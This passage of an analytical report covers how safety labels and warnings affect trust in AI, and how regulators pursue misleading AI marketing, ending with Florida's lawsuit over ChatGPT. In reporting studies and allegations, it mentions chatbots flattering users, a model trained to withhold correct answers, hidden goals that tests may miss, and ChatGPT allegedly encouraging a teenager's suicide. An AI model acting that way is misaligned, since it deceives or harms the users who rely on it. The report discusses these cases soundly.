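Tausch and colleagues tested two kinds of assurance on 520 people in Germany, who imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group got an AI adviser called FinBot with no assurance. A second got FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, an inspection body that Germans know from car safety checks. A third got FinBot with a formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program always meets its specification, and a fourth got a human adviser. Average trust in FinBot, on a five-point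 scale, was 3.16 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The average investment was about €51,700 with no assurance, €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance, and the type of assurance explained only 0.3% of the variation. The only clear effect was that people felt they understood the system better with the proof (3.30) than with no assurance (2.95), even though the proof's description explained very little about how FinBot chose investments.

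The wording may partly explain why these results differ from the large effects in *Beyond Black Boxes*. FinBot's certificate came with a statement that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", so people read the limit along with the label. If that was the reason, labels that state their limits should cause less overtrust, but neither study compared the two wordings. Some people also distinguish between the different properties without help. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found in interviews that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about how well the model performed were harder to address.

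### From stated trust to checking

People can report more trust in a product and still check it as before. The most direct evidence that a label also makes people less vigilant is second-hand. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a software vendor's summary of an academic study, describes 644 people using an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used it, people shown a certified system trusted it more than people shown an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and reported less vigilance (3.67 against 3.87). Once they had used it, these effects faded and the system's actual reliability mattered most. Certification also helped people accept correct advice from an unreliable system. If the summary is right, overtrust should be worst where users rarely find out about errors, such as an invented court case that may go unnoticed for months.

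Researchers disagree on whether people who trust a chatbot more check its answers less. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) surveyed 153 frequent users and found essentially no correlation between trust and verification (*r* = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). *The Decision to Verify* (2026) recorded which other sources people visited after a chatbot answered them, and found that higher trust made them significantly less likely to verify the answer, especially with sources other than AI. The second study is better evidence on this point because it recorded what people did, whereas people answering a survey may not remember how often they check. It also found that people who knew more about chatbots verified no more often than others, though they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Neither study varied whether a chatbot was labeled safe, so they don't show how safety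 labels affect trust or verification.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that alerts people to risks while they use a chatbot. With the tool on, people thought the chatbot's answers were less consistently correct and became more cautious about them, though their overall trust stayed largely the same. The study compared people's reports before and during use of the tool, so something else may have caused these changes. In a follow-up, 13 participants described the tool as a reminder, a check, a source of reassurance or a safety net. Someone who sees it as a safety net might rely on it for some of the checking, which would be a form of risk compensation, though this is speculative.

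Warnings have the opposite purpose to safety seals, but there is the same gap between what people say and what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot had been instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human, which had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's added that this harms relationships and well-being. These two warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations.

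No banner reliably made people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. The study could have missed a small benefit, since the estimated effect of the strongest warning on people's belief that they were right ranged from a fall of 0.20 standard deviations to a rise of 0.02. Even so, Ibrahim and colleagues have good reason to worry that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection", particularly as recent legislative proposals focus on plain disclosure, which had no reliable effect.

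Disclaimers can work on other tasks. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people answered difficult questions with a language model's help, including questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. On the LSAT questions, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice more than two other interventions did, without adding significant time. People can work out the right answer to an LSAT question themselves, which may be why a reminder helped there and not with flattery. People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had been right to rely on the model or not, since it generally rose more after wrong choices than after right ones.

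Claims about reliability can change users' results as well as their ratings. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) examined an AI that displayed a confidence score with each prediction. In one experiment, an AI that overstated its confidence led people to rely on it too much, so they gained less accuracy from its help. In another, overconfidence did harm because people relied on the AI too little. However, a confidence score on a single prediction is a much more specific claim than "safe". None of these experiments labeled a chatbot "safe" or "aligned" and then counted how often people checked its answers, so we don't yet know how much such a label would reduce checking.

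### How a better model can let more errors through

A hypothetical example shows how a drop in checking could outweigh an improvement in accuracy. Suppose an office asks a chatbot 1,000 factual questions and it gets 10% of them wrong. The staff check a random 60% of the answers and spot every error in the ones they check, so they catch 60 of the 100 errors and miss 40. The developer then releases a model that is wrong only 6% of the time and advertises it as its safest yet. This reassures the staff, who now check only 20% of the answers. They catch 12 of the 60 errors and miss 48, so the number of undetected errors rises by a fifth even though the error rate has fallen by two-fifths.

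The result is worse if the model earned the label by refusing more harmful requests and its facts are no better than before:

| | Errors per 1,000 answers | Answers checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no label | 100 | 600 | 60 | 40 |
| More accurate model, labelled safe | 60 | 200 | 12 | 48 |
| Model with better refusals but the same accuracy, labelled safe | 100 | 200 | 20 | 80 |

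In general, the share of answers that are wrong and go undetected is *e*(1 − *cd*), where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of answers checked and *d* is the chance that a check catches an error. With perfect checks, the more accurate model leaves more errors undetected than the old one only if the staff check fewer than a third of its answers. If its error rate were below 4%, they would miss fewer errors than before even if they checked nothing. If a check catches only 80% of errors, the old model leaves 52 undetected and the more accurate one about 50. The office then does slightly better with the more accurate model, because it loses less by cutting back on checks that caught fewer errors.

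These numbers are invented, and a drop from 60% to 20% is probably much larger than a label alone would cause. Such a drop isn't always a mistake. The staff do 400 fewer checks and miss eight more errors, which might be a good trade-off for restaurant recommendations and a terrible one for drug doses. It is risk compensation if they know the figures and accept the trade-off, but overtrust if they think the new model is hardly ever wrong.

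### A medical test with real users

The error rate depends on what people tell the model and what they take from its answer, as well as on the model itself, but the arithmetic treats it as a fixed property of the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found this dependence in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study of 1,298 people in Britain. The study has since come up in Florida's lawsuit over the marketing of ChatGPT.

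Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

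When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

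Information went missing in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, well below their score when they had the full scenario. When they did mention one, users often failed to pick it out. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

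The usual tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores were unrelated to real people's scores on the same scenarios. The two clinics described earlier, which got different results from the same model, were a thought experiment about this problem. Bean and colleagues found it with real people, and a company that had tested only the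 model would have missed it.

The study is limited because participants read about symptoms they did not have and the models date from 2024. Newer models score higher on medical tests and may be better at asking for missing details, but Bean and colleagues could not say whether that would carry over to real users. They recommend testing with people before any medical deployment.

The study also did not vary a label, and overtrust alone doesn't explain its results. Many users saw a correct suggestion and left it out of their answer, which is closer to disuse. A label that raised their trust might have led some of them to accept the suggestion. But about two-thirds of the conditions the models suggested were wrong, and the label would have made those more believable too.

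## Enforcement against false AI claims to customers and investors

A company can break American advertising law by making a claim that is likely to mislead buyers about something that matters to them. Regulators don't need to find a buyer who was misled or prove that the claim made anyone careless. They do have to compare the claim with the evidence the company held, and since 2024 federal and state regulators have done this for a range of AI products. Nearly all the claims they challenged were about a specific number or feature. It is less certain that the law applies to a company that only calls its model "safe".

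### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC (1983) defined "deceptive" in a letter to Congress and still uses that definition. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. A company can fail this test without intending to mislead anyone. Intent still matters as evidence, because the FTC presumes that an interpretation of a claim is reasonable if the company meant to convey it.

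The FTC treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material, so it would rarely have to prove that buyers care whether a chatbot is safe. Establishing what the claim means is harder. The words of an express claim settle its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement and sometimes needs outside evidence, such as a survey, of how people understand it. If reasonable people read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Outlandish readings don't count, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Accurate text may not cure a false headline, because reasonable readers may only glance at the headline. A developer that calls its model safe in an announcement therefore can't count on the system card to supply the exceptions.

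The FTC generally leaves puffery alone, since ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. "The most delightful assistant ever made" would probably qualify. But context can turn a boast into a factual claim. In 1978 the FTC rejected a seller's argument that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

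Companies must also have a reasonable basis for any objective claim, express or implied, before they publish it (FTC, 1984). How much evidence they need depends on factors including the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field think reasonable. If an advertisement mentions tests, the company must have tests with the results it claims. A developer that wrote "tests show our chatbot gives safe medical advice" would need tests of medical advice, and a high refusal rate on requests for bomb recipes would not support the claim. This substantiation duty greatly helps regulators, who can win by showing that a company lacked good evidence, without proving that its product fails. A company that lacked a reasonable basis has broken the law even if later evidence proves its claim true, though the FTC often won't sue in that case.

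### What securities law adds

Investors have separate protection against false statements. The Supreme Court considers a misstatement material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, also requires intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Private investors who sue under it must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

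The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has an easier route against investment advisers. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024) identifies the provisions it used in its first two AI cases as Sections 206(2) and 206(4) of the Investment Advisers Act. Negligence is enough to violate either of them. ("AI-washing" means exaggerating or inventing a product's use of AI.)

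A developer that sincerely but carelessly overstated its model's safety could therefore violate consumer law and still have a good defence against a fraud suit by its shareholders. Puffery is a strong defence in those suits too. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court held that an insurer's statements about its commitment to regulatory compliance were too generic for investors to rely on. A court could reach the same conclusion about general statements of commitment to safety in a prospectus such as Anthropic's.

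### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner called Express to stadiums, hospitals and schools. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. When the FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, the company had scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states.

According to the FTC's announcement, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Evolv also insisted that Express was a "weapons detection" system, not a metal detector. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that the complaint called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanner detects only metal.

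The evidence against these claims came partly from schools. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, and someone then stabbed a student with it. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, but acknowledged that it would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. It also advised schools to install conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand, which made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was meant to replace.

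Several of Evolv's claims may have been close to true at some sensitivity setting. The scanner ignored more laptops at low sensitivity and found more knives at high sensitivity, but schools had paid for a scanner that did both at once. The same trade-off affects claims about chatbots, since a model can refuse every harmful request if it also refuses many harmless ones. A buyer can learn little from a model's refusal rate on harmful prompts without also knowing its rate on ordinary ones.

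The FTC also challenged Evolv's claims about its evidence, as *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes. Evolv had advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and sponsored luncheons at its conferences. The claim of independence would have been misleading even if the scanner had worked perfectly. AI developers who cite outside evaluators in their announcements run a similar risk if they don't disclose their own part in the evaluation.

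Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), forbids it from making claims about detection, false alarms, testing and many other subjects unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". This means evidence that qualified people gathered objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The order covers implied claims, including any that a product's name conveys. It separately lists claims about detecting weapons "while ignoring harmless personal items", so Evolv can't support such a claim by showing that its product detects weapons at one setting and ignores harmless items at another.

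Schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more scanners, presumably because they had a better chance to judge the product. Evolv paid no fine. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court had ruled that the FTC could not obtain money for past deception under the provision it used against Evolv. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that even the right to cancel rewrote existing contracts and hardly qualified as an injunction. Ferguson replied that the remedy only prevented Evolv from enforcing, in future, contracts it had won by misrepresentation, but conceded that the FTC was "on the very edge of its authority".

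Evolv said that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology, according to PYMNTS's *FTC: Evolv Oversold Abilities of AI-Powered Weapon Detector*. That is partly fair, because the case was about marketing and a scanner that misses some knives may still be worth having. But the complaint also alleged that its Express scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, which is surely a charge about effectiveness. NBC Chicago reported that investors were also suing Evolv, alleging that it had overstated what the scanners could do, and that the SEC was investigating.

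### Pieces Technologies and the hallucination rate

For a weapons scanner, reliability and safety are hard to separate, because a missed knife is both an error and a danger. They are easier to separate in a case that Texas settled two months earlier with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for drafting summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four large Texas hospitals used the software, and the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries across all its clients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

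Language models sometimes produce false or misleading statements, called hallucinations. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), Pieces advertised "critical" and "severe" hallucination rates for its software of less than .001% and less than 1 per 100,000, which are the same rate.

The number's meaning depends on what Pieces counted and which errors qualify as severe. Suppose a typical summary contains 20 statements. If the rate applies to whole summaries, 5.4 million of them would contain at most about 54 severe errors. If it applies to single statements, they could contain up to about 1,080.

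Supporting a rate this low takes a lot of evidence. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen outputs and find no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. A company with millions of summaries could do this in principle, but it would take an enormous amount of doctors' time.

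Texas alleged that the rate Pieces advertised was "likely inaccurate" and that the advertising "may have violated" the state's consumer protection law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The state doesn't seem to have published a rate of its own. Some coverage dropped the hedges, such as a Texas Scorecard report that the investigation had found the rate inaccurate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that the rate was correct.

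The remedy was better than the public argument about it. Texas let Pieces keep advertising its figures if it either clearly explained what they meant or had an outside auditor substantiate them. The company also agreed to make sure hospital staff knew how far to rely on its software. The agreement runs for five years, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one year on request.

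When announcing the settlement, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton said that AI companies that are not open about their products' risks and limitations unnecessarily put "Texans' safety at risk", Legal Newsline reported. Pieces complained that this misrepresented an agreement whose "sole focus" was its hallucination rate. Paxton had some reason to connect hallucinations to safety, because a false entry in a medical record can lead to the wrong treatment. But how many patients are harmed also depends on which facts are wrong and whether a doctor notices. Texas had questioned a claim about reliability, but its announcement implied that the product was dangerous. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* goes further and describes the disputed statements as being about "the accuracy and safety of the products".

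### Delphia and Global Predictions

The SEC's first two AI cases were simpler because they were about whether a capability existed at all. In March 2024 the agency announced settlements with two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Delphia had told clients that it used their data to "make our artificial intelligence smarter" so it could predict which companies were "about to make it big". Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts".

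During an SEC examination in July 2021, Delphia admitted that it had not used any client's data and had not created an algorithm to do so, according to Thomson Reuters. It then appointed a compliance manager and hired two outside consulting firms, but some of the false claims continued until August 2023. Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Both accepted a censure and an order not to repeat the violations, without admitting or denying the findings. The Global Predictions penalty also covered conduct unrelated to AI, including a false claim to offer a tax-saving service. The company said that it had clarified its marketing and was "pleased to put this behind us", according to Bloomberg, cited in ABI's *SEC Fines Two Firms for Bogus Artificial Intelligence Claims*.

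The SEC didn't have to measure how well either firm's forecasts performed. If Delphia had built the system it described and it had picked bad stocks, its statements about how it used client data would still have been true. The California DMV's case against the name "Full Self-Driving" was similar in this respect.

### Workado and IntelliVision

Other claims require measurement, and the result can depend on what the tester chooses to measure. Workado sold a tool meant to detect AI-written text. The company said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was designed mainly to classify academic writing, and that the tool, advertised as 98% accurate, was right only 53% of the time on general text. Testing the tool on student essays might have supported a claim about that kind of writing, but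 Workado was selling to people who wanted to check all kinds.

The FTC's case against IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, is a more useful precedent for words such as "safe" because the company had promised "zero gender or racial bias", and people disagree about what bias is. The FTC could check two of the company's other claims against a ranking and a count. IntelliVision had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates in the world, but its software was not among the hundred best in government tests. It also claimed to have trained the software on "millions" of faces when it had used 100,000.

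The FTC alleged that this promise was false because the software's error rates differed substantially by sex and race. Ferguson supported the charge in another *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), but declined to define bias as unequal error rates. He noted that someone might define it by the developers' intentions, or by how carefully they had tried to avoid artificial disparities. Because IntelliVision had not told customers which definition it meant, it had to substantiate "all reasonable interpretations" of the claim, including equal error rates.

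By the same reasoning, an AI developer that called its chatbot "safe" without explaining the term would need evidence for more than one claim. A parent might reasonably take the word to mean that the chatbot won't discuss suicide methods with a child, and a patient might take it to mean that its advice about medicines is sound. However, IntelliVision settled, so no court tested this reasoning. Its claim was also unusually absolute, since "zero bias" is false if the software has any bias at all, whereas few people would take "safe" to mean that nothing can ever go wrong.

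### A narrower approach since 2025

The FTC announced its first group of AI cases, Operation AI Comply, in September 2024. In July 2025, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review existing investigations and orders and to seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its Operation AI Comply order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews. The FTC had alleged that Rytr was giving people the means to deceive others, and Rytr had agreed to stop offering a review-writing service. On reconsideration, the FTC found no violation because the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself or had reason to know that its users would. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) notes that the decision relied on Ferguson's earlier dissent. Ferguson,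 who now chairs the FTC, had warned against banning a tool because someone might use it for fraud.

Rytr's case was about misuse, and the reversal did not loosen the rules on false advertising. DiResta describes several later settlements. Air AI, which the FTC accused of making unsupported claims about earnings and product performance, agreed to an $18 million judgment. FBA Machine, which had allegedly guaranteed income from online shops run with AI software, agreed to a $15.7 million judgment, part of which the FTC suspended because the defendants could not pay. A media conglomerate and two smaller firms sold an AI advertising service called "Active Listening" that supposedly picked up conversations through people's devices. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to conversations, and the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. The conglomerate agreed to pay $880,000.

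The number of cases also suggests that the FTC remains interested. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, many of them about claims made to other businesses. Some were against vendors that supplied misleading marketing material for others to use. These cases are consistent with the Rytr decision because the vendors supplied the deceptive claims themselves, whereas Rytr supplied a general writing tool. Fleischaker adds that investors filed multiple AI-washing suits in 2026.

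Under this approach, a developer's legal risk depends more on what it claims about a model than on what the model can do. If a developer advertises strong safeguards against fraud, it needs evidence that they work. A competitor that has weaker safeguards but never mentions them faces much less risk of FTC action, so the policy may encourage companies to say nothing about how well their models resist misuse.

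### The proposed statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed treating AI companies' general marketing as an implied promise of accuracy. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 31 July, and DiResta still described it as a proposal in mid-August.

According to Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, the FTC quotes AI companies' own advertising as evidence that developers have promised users the best answer their systems can produce. It argues that a developer breaks this promise if it secretly designs its model to put another objective ahead of a correct answer. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to correct for "historical injustices" when answering a factual question. The developer could avoid liability by disclosing this prominently enough to change what users expect, but a line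 in the terms of service would not be enough.

Ordinary hallucinations would not count as deception unless the company misrepresented how often they happen. This distinction is sensible because a model that invents a court case when it doesn't know the answer is unreliable, while one trained by its developer to withhold a correct answer may be highly reliable at doing what the developer wants but is not aligned with what the user wants. The distinction would be hard to apply to content moderation. Users can see a refusal, so it doesn't deceive them, but a model might also leave out part of an answer for safety reasons without telling the user, and it isn't obvious how prominently a developer would have to disclose that.

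The proposal also targets state law, singling out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The FTC thinks the act could push companies to alter correct outputs to avoid liability for discriminatory results. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the FTC suggests federal law may override state laws that require such alterations. A policy statement creates no new obligations, but companies can use it to judge whom the agency might sue.

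Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC has identified no false advertisement and no deceived consumer, and that the proposal conflicts with the First Amendment. The law firm BCLP (2026) says that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". In comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) treats cases about express, falsifiable claims, such as those against Evolv and Workado, as settled law.

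The complaint about evidence is the most persuasive. Under its 1983 test, the FTC can often infer an implied claim from the advertisement itself, but it normally has a particular advertisement to examine. Here it attributes a single promise to a whole industry, whose members have said many different things about their products. Two commissioners, both Republicans, approved the proposal at the direction of an executive order. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that commissioners whom the president can remove at will are likely to follow the president's priorities. A broad theory of implied claims gives such an agency a lot of discretion over whom to pursue.

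### Whether the law rewards vagueness

Enforcement so far suggests that a precise claim is more likely to get a company into trouble than a vague one. Pieces published an error rate, which gave Texas a specific claim to investigate. A competitor that promised only "accuracy you can trust" would have been much less likely to be investigated, even if its software made more mistakes. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should never publish an error rate.

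Vague wording gives companies limited legal protection, because implied claims are also actionable. The FTC's decision *In the Matter of Thompson Medical Company, Inc* (1984) restricted the use of the name "Aspercreme" for products without a significant amount of aspirin, and required an explicit disclaimer in television and radio advertisements. The name only implied that the product contained aspirin, much as "Autopilot" only implied that a car needs no attention. Ferguson's view of "bias" goes further, since it makes an undefined word harder to substantiate than a defined one. A company that describes its AI as "safe" may have to support several claims, rather than the single claim in "refuses 98% of requests for weapons instructions in our tests".

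Vague claims take more work to prosecute than specific ones. The regulator must first show what reasonable people take the claim to mean, and then that the company lacked evidence for it in that sense. "Safe" probably has enough ordinary meaning to meet this test, at least when the advertisement mentions children or health. "Aligned" may not, because if most consumers have no settled idea of what the word means, it is hard to show that they drew a false conclusion from it.

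If a court did treat "aligned" as a factual claim that the model has no dangerous goals, developers would struggle to substantiate it. The order against Evolv requires methods that a profession generally accepts as accurate, and no such method exists for detecting a model's hidden goals. Santos-Grueiro showed that behavioural tests alone may not reveal them. A developer could respond by claiming only what its tests support, but it would take less work to retreat to a phrase such as "built with safety in mind", which a court might well dismiss as puffery.

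Customers sometimes correct for misleading claims about AI. A hospital buying software will probably ask for an error rate, and a supplier that refuses to give one may lose the sale. People who use a free chatbot have no such leverage. The FTC is slower to bring cases over cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily judge, because sellers of those products need repeat customers. A chatbot is cheap and people use it constantly, but they often can't tell whether its answer about a drug interaction was right, so bad answers may not drive them away.

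Regulators can also reduce the incentive through the remedies they choose. Texas let Pieces keep its figure if it explained or audited it, which left the company with a reason to publish a better one. Legislators can specify the subject of the claim in the law, as California did when it banned certain false statements about catastrophic risk in its frontier AI law. The less tested approach is to sue over a general word and argue about its meaning in court, as Florida is doing over the marketing of ChatGPT as "safe".

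## Florida's lawsuit over marketing ChatGPT as safe

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the design and marketing of ChatGPT. Mealey's' *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the suit opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's website stating that the chatbot was "built with safety in mind". A cautious company might retreat to this kind of phrase, but the state's lawyers reply "Not so" in the first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026).

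The 83-page complaint has ten counts. Four rely on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, whose test for deception is much the same as the FTC's. The others are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Much of the complaint comes from news reports and other people's lawsuits. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether any of its allegations are true.

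### What OpenAI told customers

Florida's lawyers group OpenAI's statements under a heading that accuses it of marketing ChatGPT as "Trustworthy, Reliable, and Safe". The statements are about several different properties:

| Statement | Where it appeared | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" | ChatGPT's page for parents | How the company designed the product |
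| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI's safety page | The company's priorities |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | LinkedIn | Content moderation and settings for teenagers |
| ChatGPT can help people manage their healthcare | Social media posts | Reliability, and low risk in medical use |
| ChatGPT can help run a 2,000-acre farm or a family tamale business | Advertising campaigns | Capability and reliability |
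| Its research tool produces "cited, structured outputs" | Help page | Capability and reliability |
| ChatGPT agent beats people at realistic data science tasks | Company blog | Capability, as measured by a test |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Altman's promotion of the model | Capability |

Only the first three mention safety. OpenAI defines the word on its safety page as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". This makes safety something the company does rather than a property of ChatGPT, and it sets no limit on how much harm may remain. A company could practise safety in this sense and still sell a product that an engineer would call unsafe. The definition also follows a sentence about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, so parents can learn little from it about whether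 a 14-year-old should use today's chatbot.

The message about teenagers is more specific. "Helps keep" is a weaker claim than "keeps", but a parent could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT protects teenagers by default.

As Florida describes them, the farming and business advertisements imply that ChatGPT is competent and reliable. Florida objects that they never mention it can be wrong. ChatGPT has long displayed a warning beneath its chat box that it can make mistakes, so OpenAI could argue, as Tesla did, that customers can't use the product without seeing a warning about its limits. OpenAI's argument would be stronger than Tesla's, because a chatbot can make mistakes and still be useful to a farmer, so the warning doesn't contradict the advertisements.

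### From "not reliable" to "dangerous"

Florida first argues that ChatGPT is "shockingly unreliable". It cites an international study in which AI chatbots misrepresented the news about 45% of the time, and a Washington Post review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that found conspiracy theories. It also describes lawyers whose court filings cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Courts fined one in California $10,000, one in New York $5,000 and one in Florida $1,000, and ordered the Florida lawyer to stop working on the case. ChatGPT also gave people wrong tax advice and told them they did not need an accountant.

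The next part of the complaint begins, "ChatGPT's unreliability is dangerous." That inference is sound for medical advice, because a wrong answer can injure someone who acts on it. Florida's evidence includes the study by Bean and colleagues and the 2025 death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager. Nelson's parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine two substances.

Many of the other deaths in the complaint have little to do with accuracy. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from doing something that might have alerted his family. If so, content moderation failed. Florida also blames ChatGPT's sycophancy.

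The complaint also describes a shooting that same month at Florida State University, which killed two people. Florida alleges that ChatGPT had answered the accused student's questions about firearms and the campus. It does not allege that those answers were wrong, and a more reliable chatbot might have been more useful to him. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT failed to resist misuse.

Florida also alleges that ChatGPT weakens people's thinking, citing an MIT Media Lab study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who relied on a chatbot to write essays. A perfectly accurate and inoffensive chatbot could have the same effect, perhaps a stronger one, since its users would have less reason to think about its answers.

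The deception count treats all these failures as one problem. It alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT is safe, partly by calling safety a core part of its mission, while knowing that the chatbot often gives "false or dangerous information". The count thus treats a statement about the company's priorities as a claim about the product, and uses both invented court cases and encouragement of self-harm as evidence against that claim. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the privacy group EPIC, does the same when it contrasts marketing ChatGPT "as safe" with bad medical advice, help in planning killings and instructions to children considering suicide.

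Florida doesn't have to distinguish between these properties. A product can be unsafe for several reasons, and under Ferguson's reasoning about "bias", OpenAI would be answerable for every reasonable meaning of "safe". But to prove deception, the state has to show that its evidence contradicts something OpenAI said or implied.

### Which evidence contradicts which statement

The evidence about reliability often doesn't match the advertisements well. The 45% figure covers several chatbots, so it isn't an error rate for ChatGPT, and none of the advertisements Florida describes is about news. The Washington Post's examples show that ChatGPT can say outrageous things, but not how often it does. Florida offers no evidence that ChatGPT gives farmers bad advice. The invented court cases could contradict the promise of "cited, structured outputs", since citing a nonexistent case is worse than citing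 nothing. However, Florida does not allege that the lawyers used the research tool OpenAI was describing, and errors in an ordinary chat would be weaker evidence against that promise.

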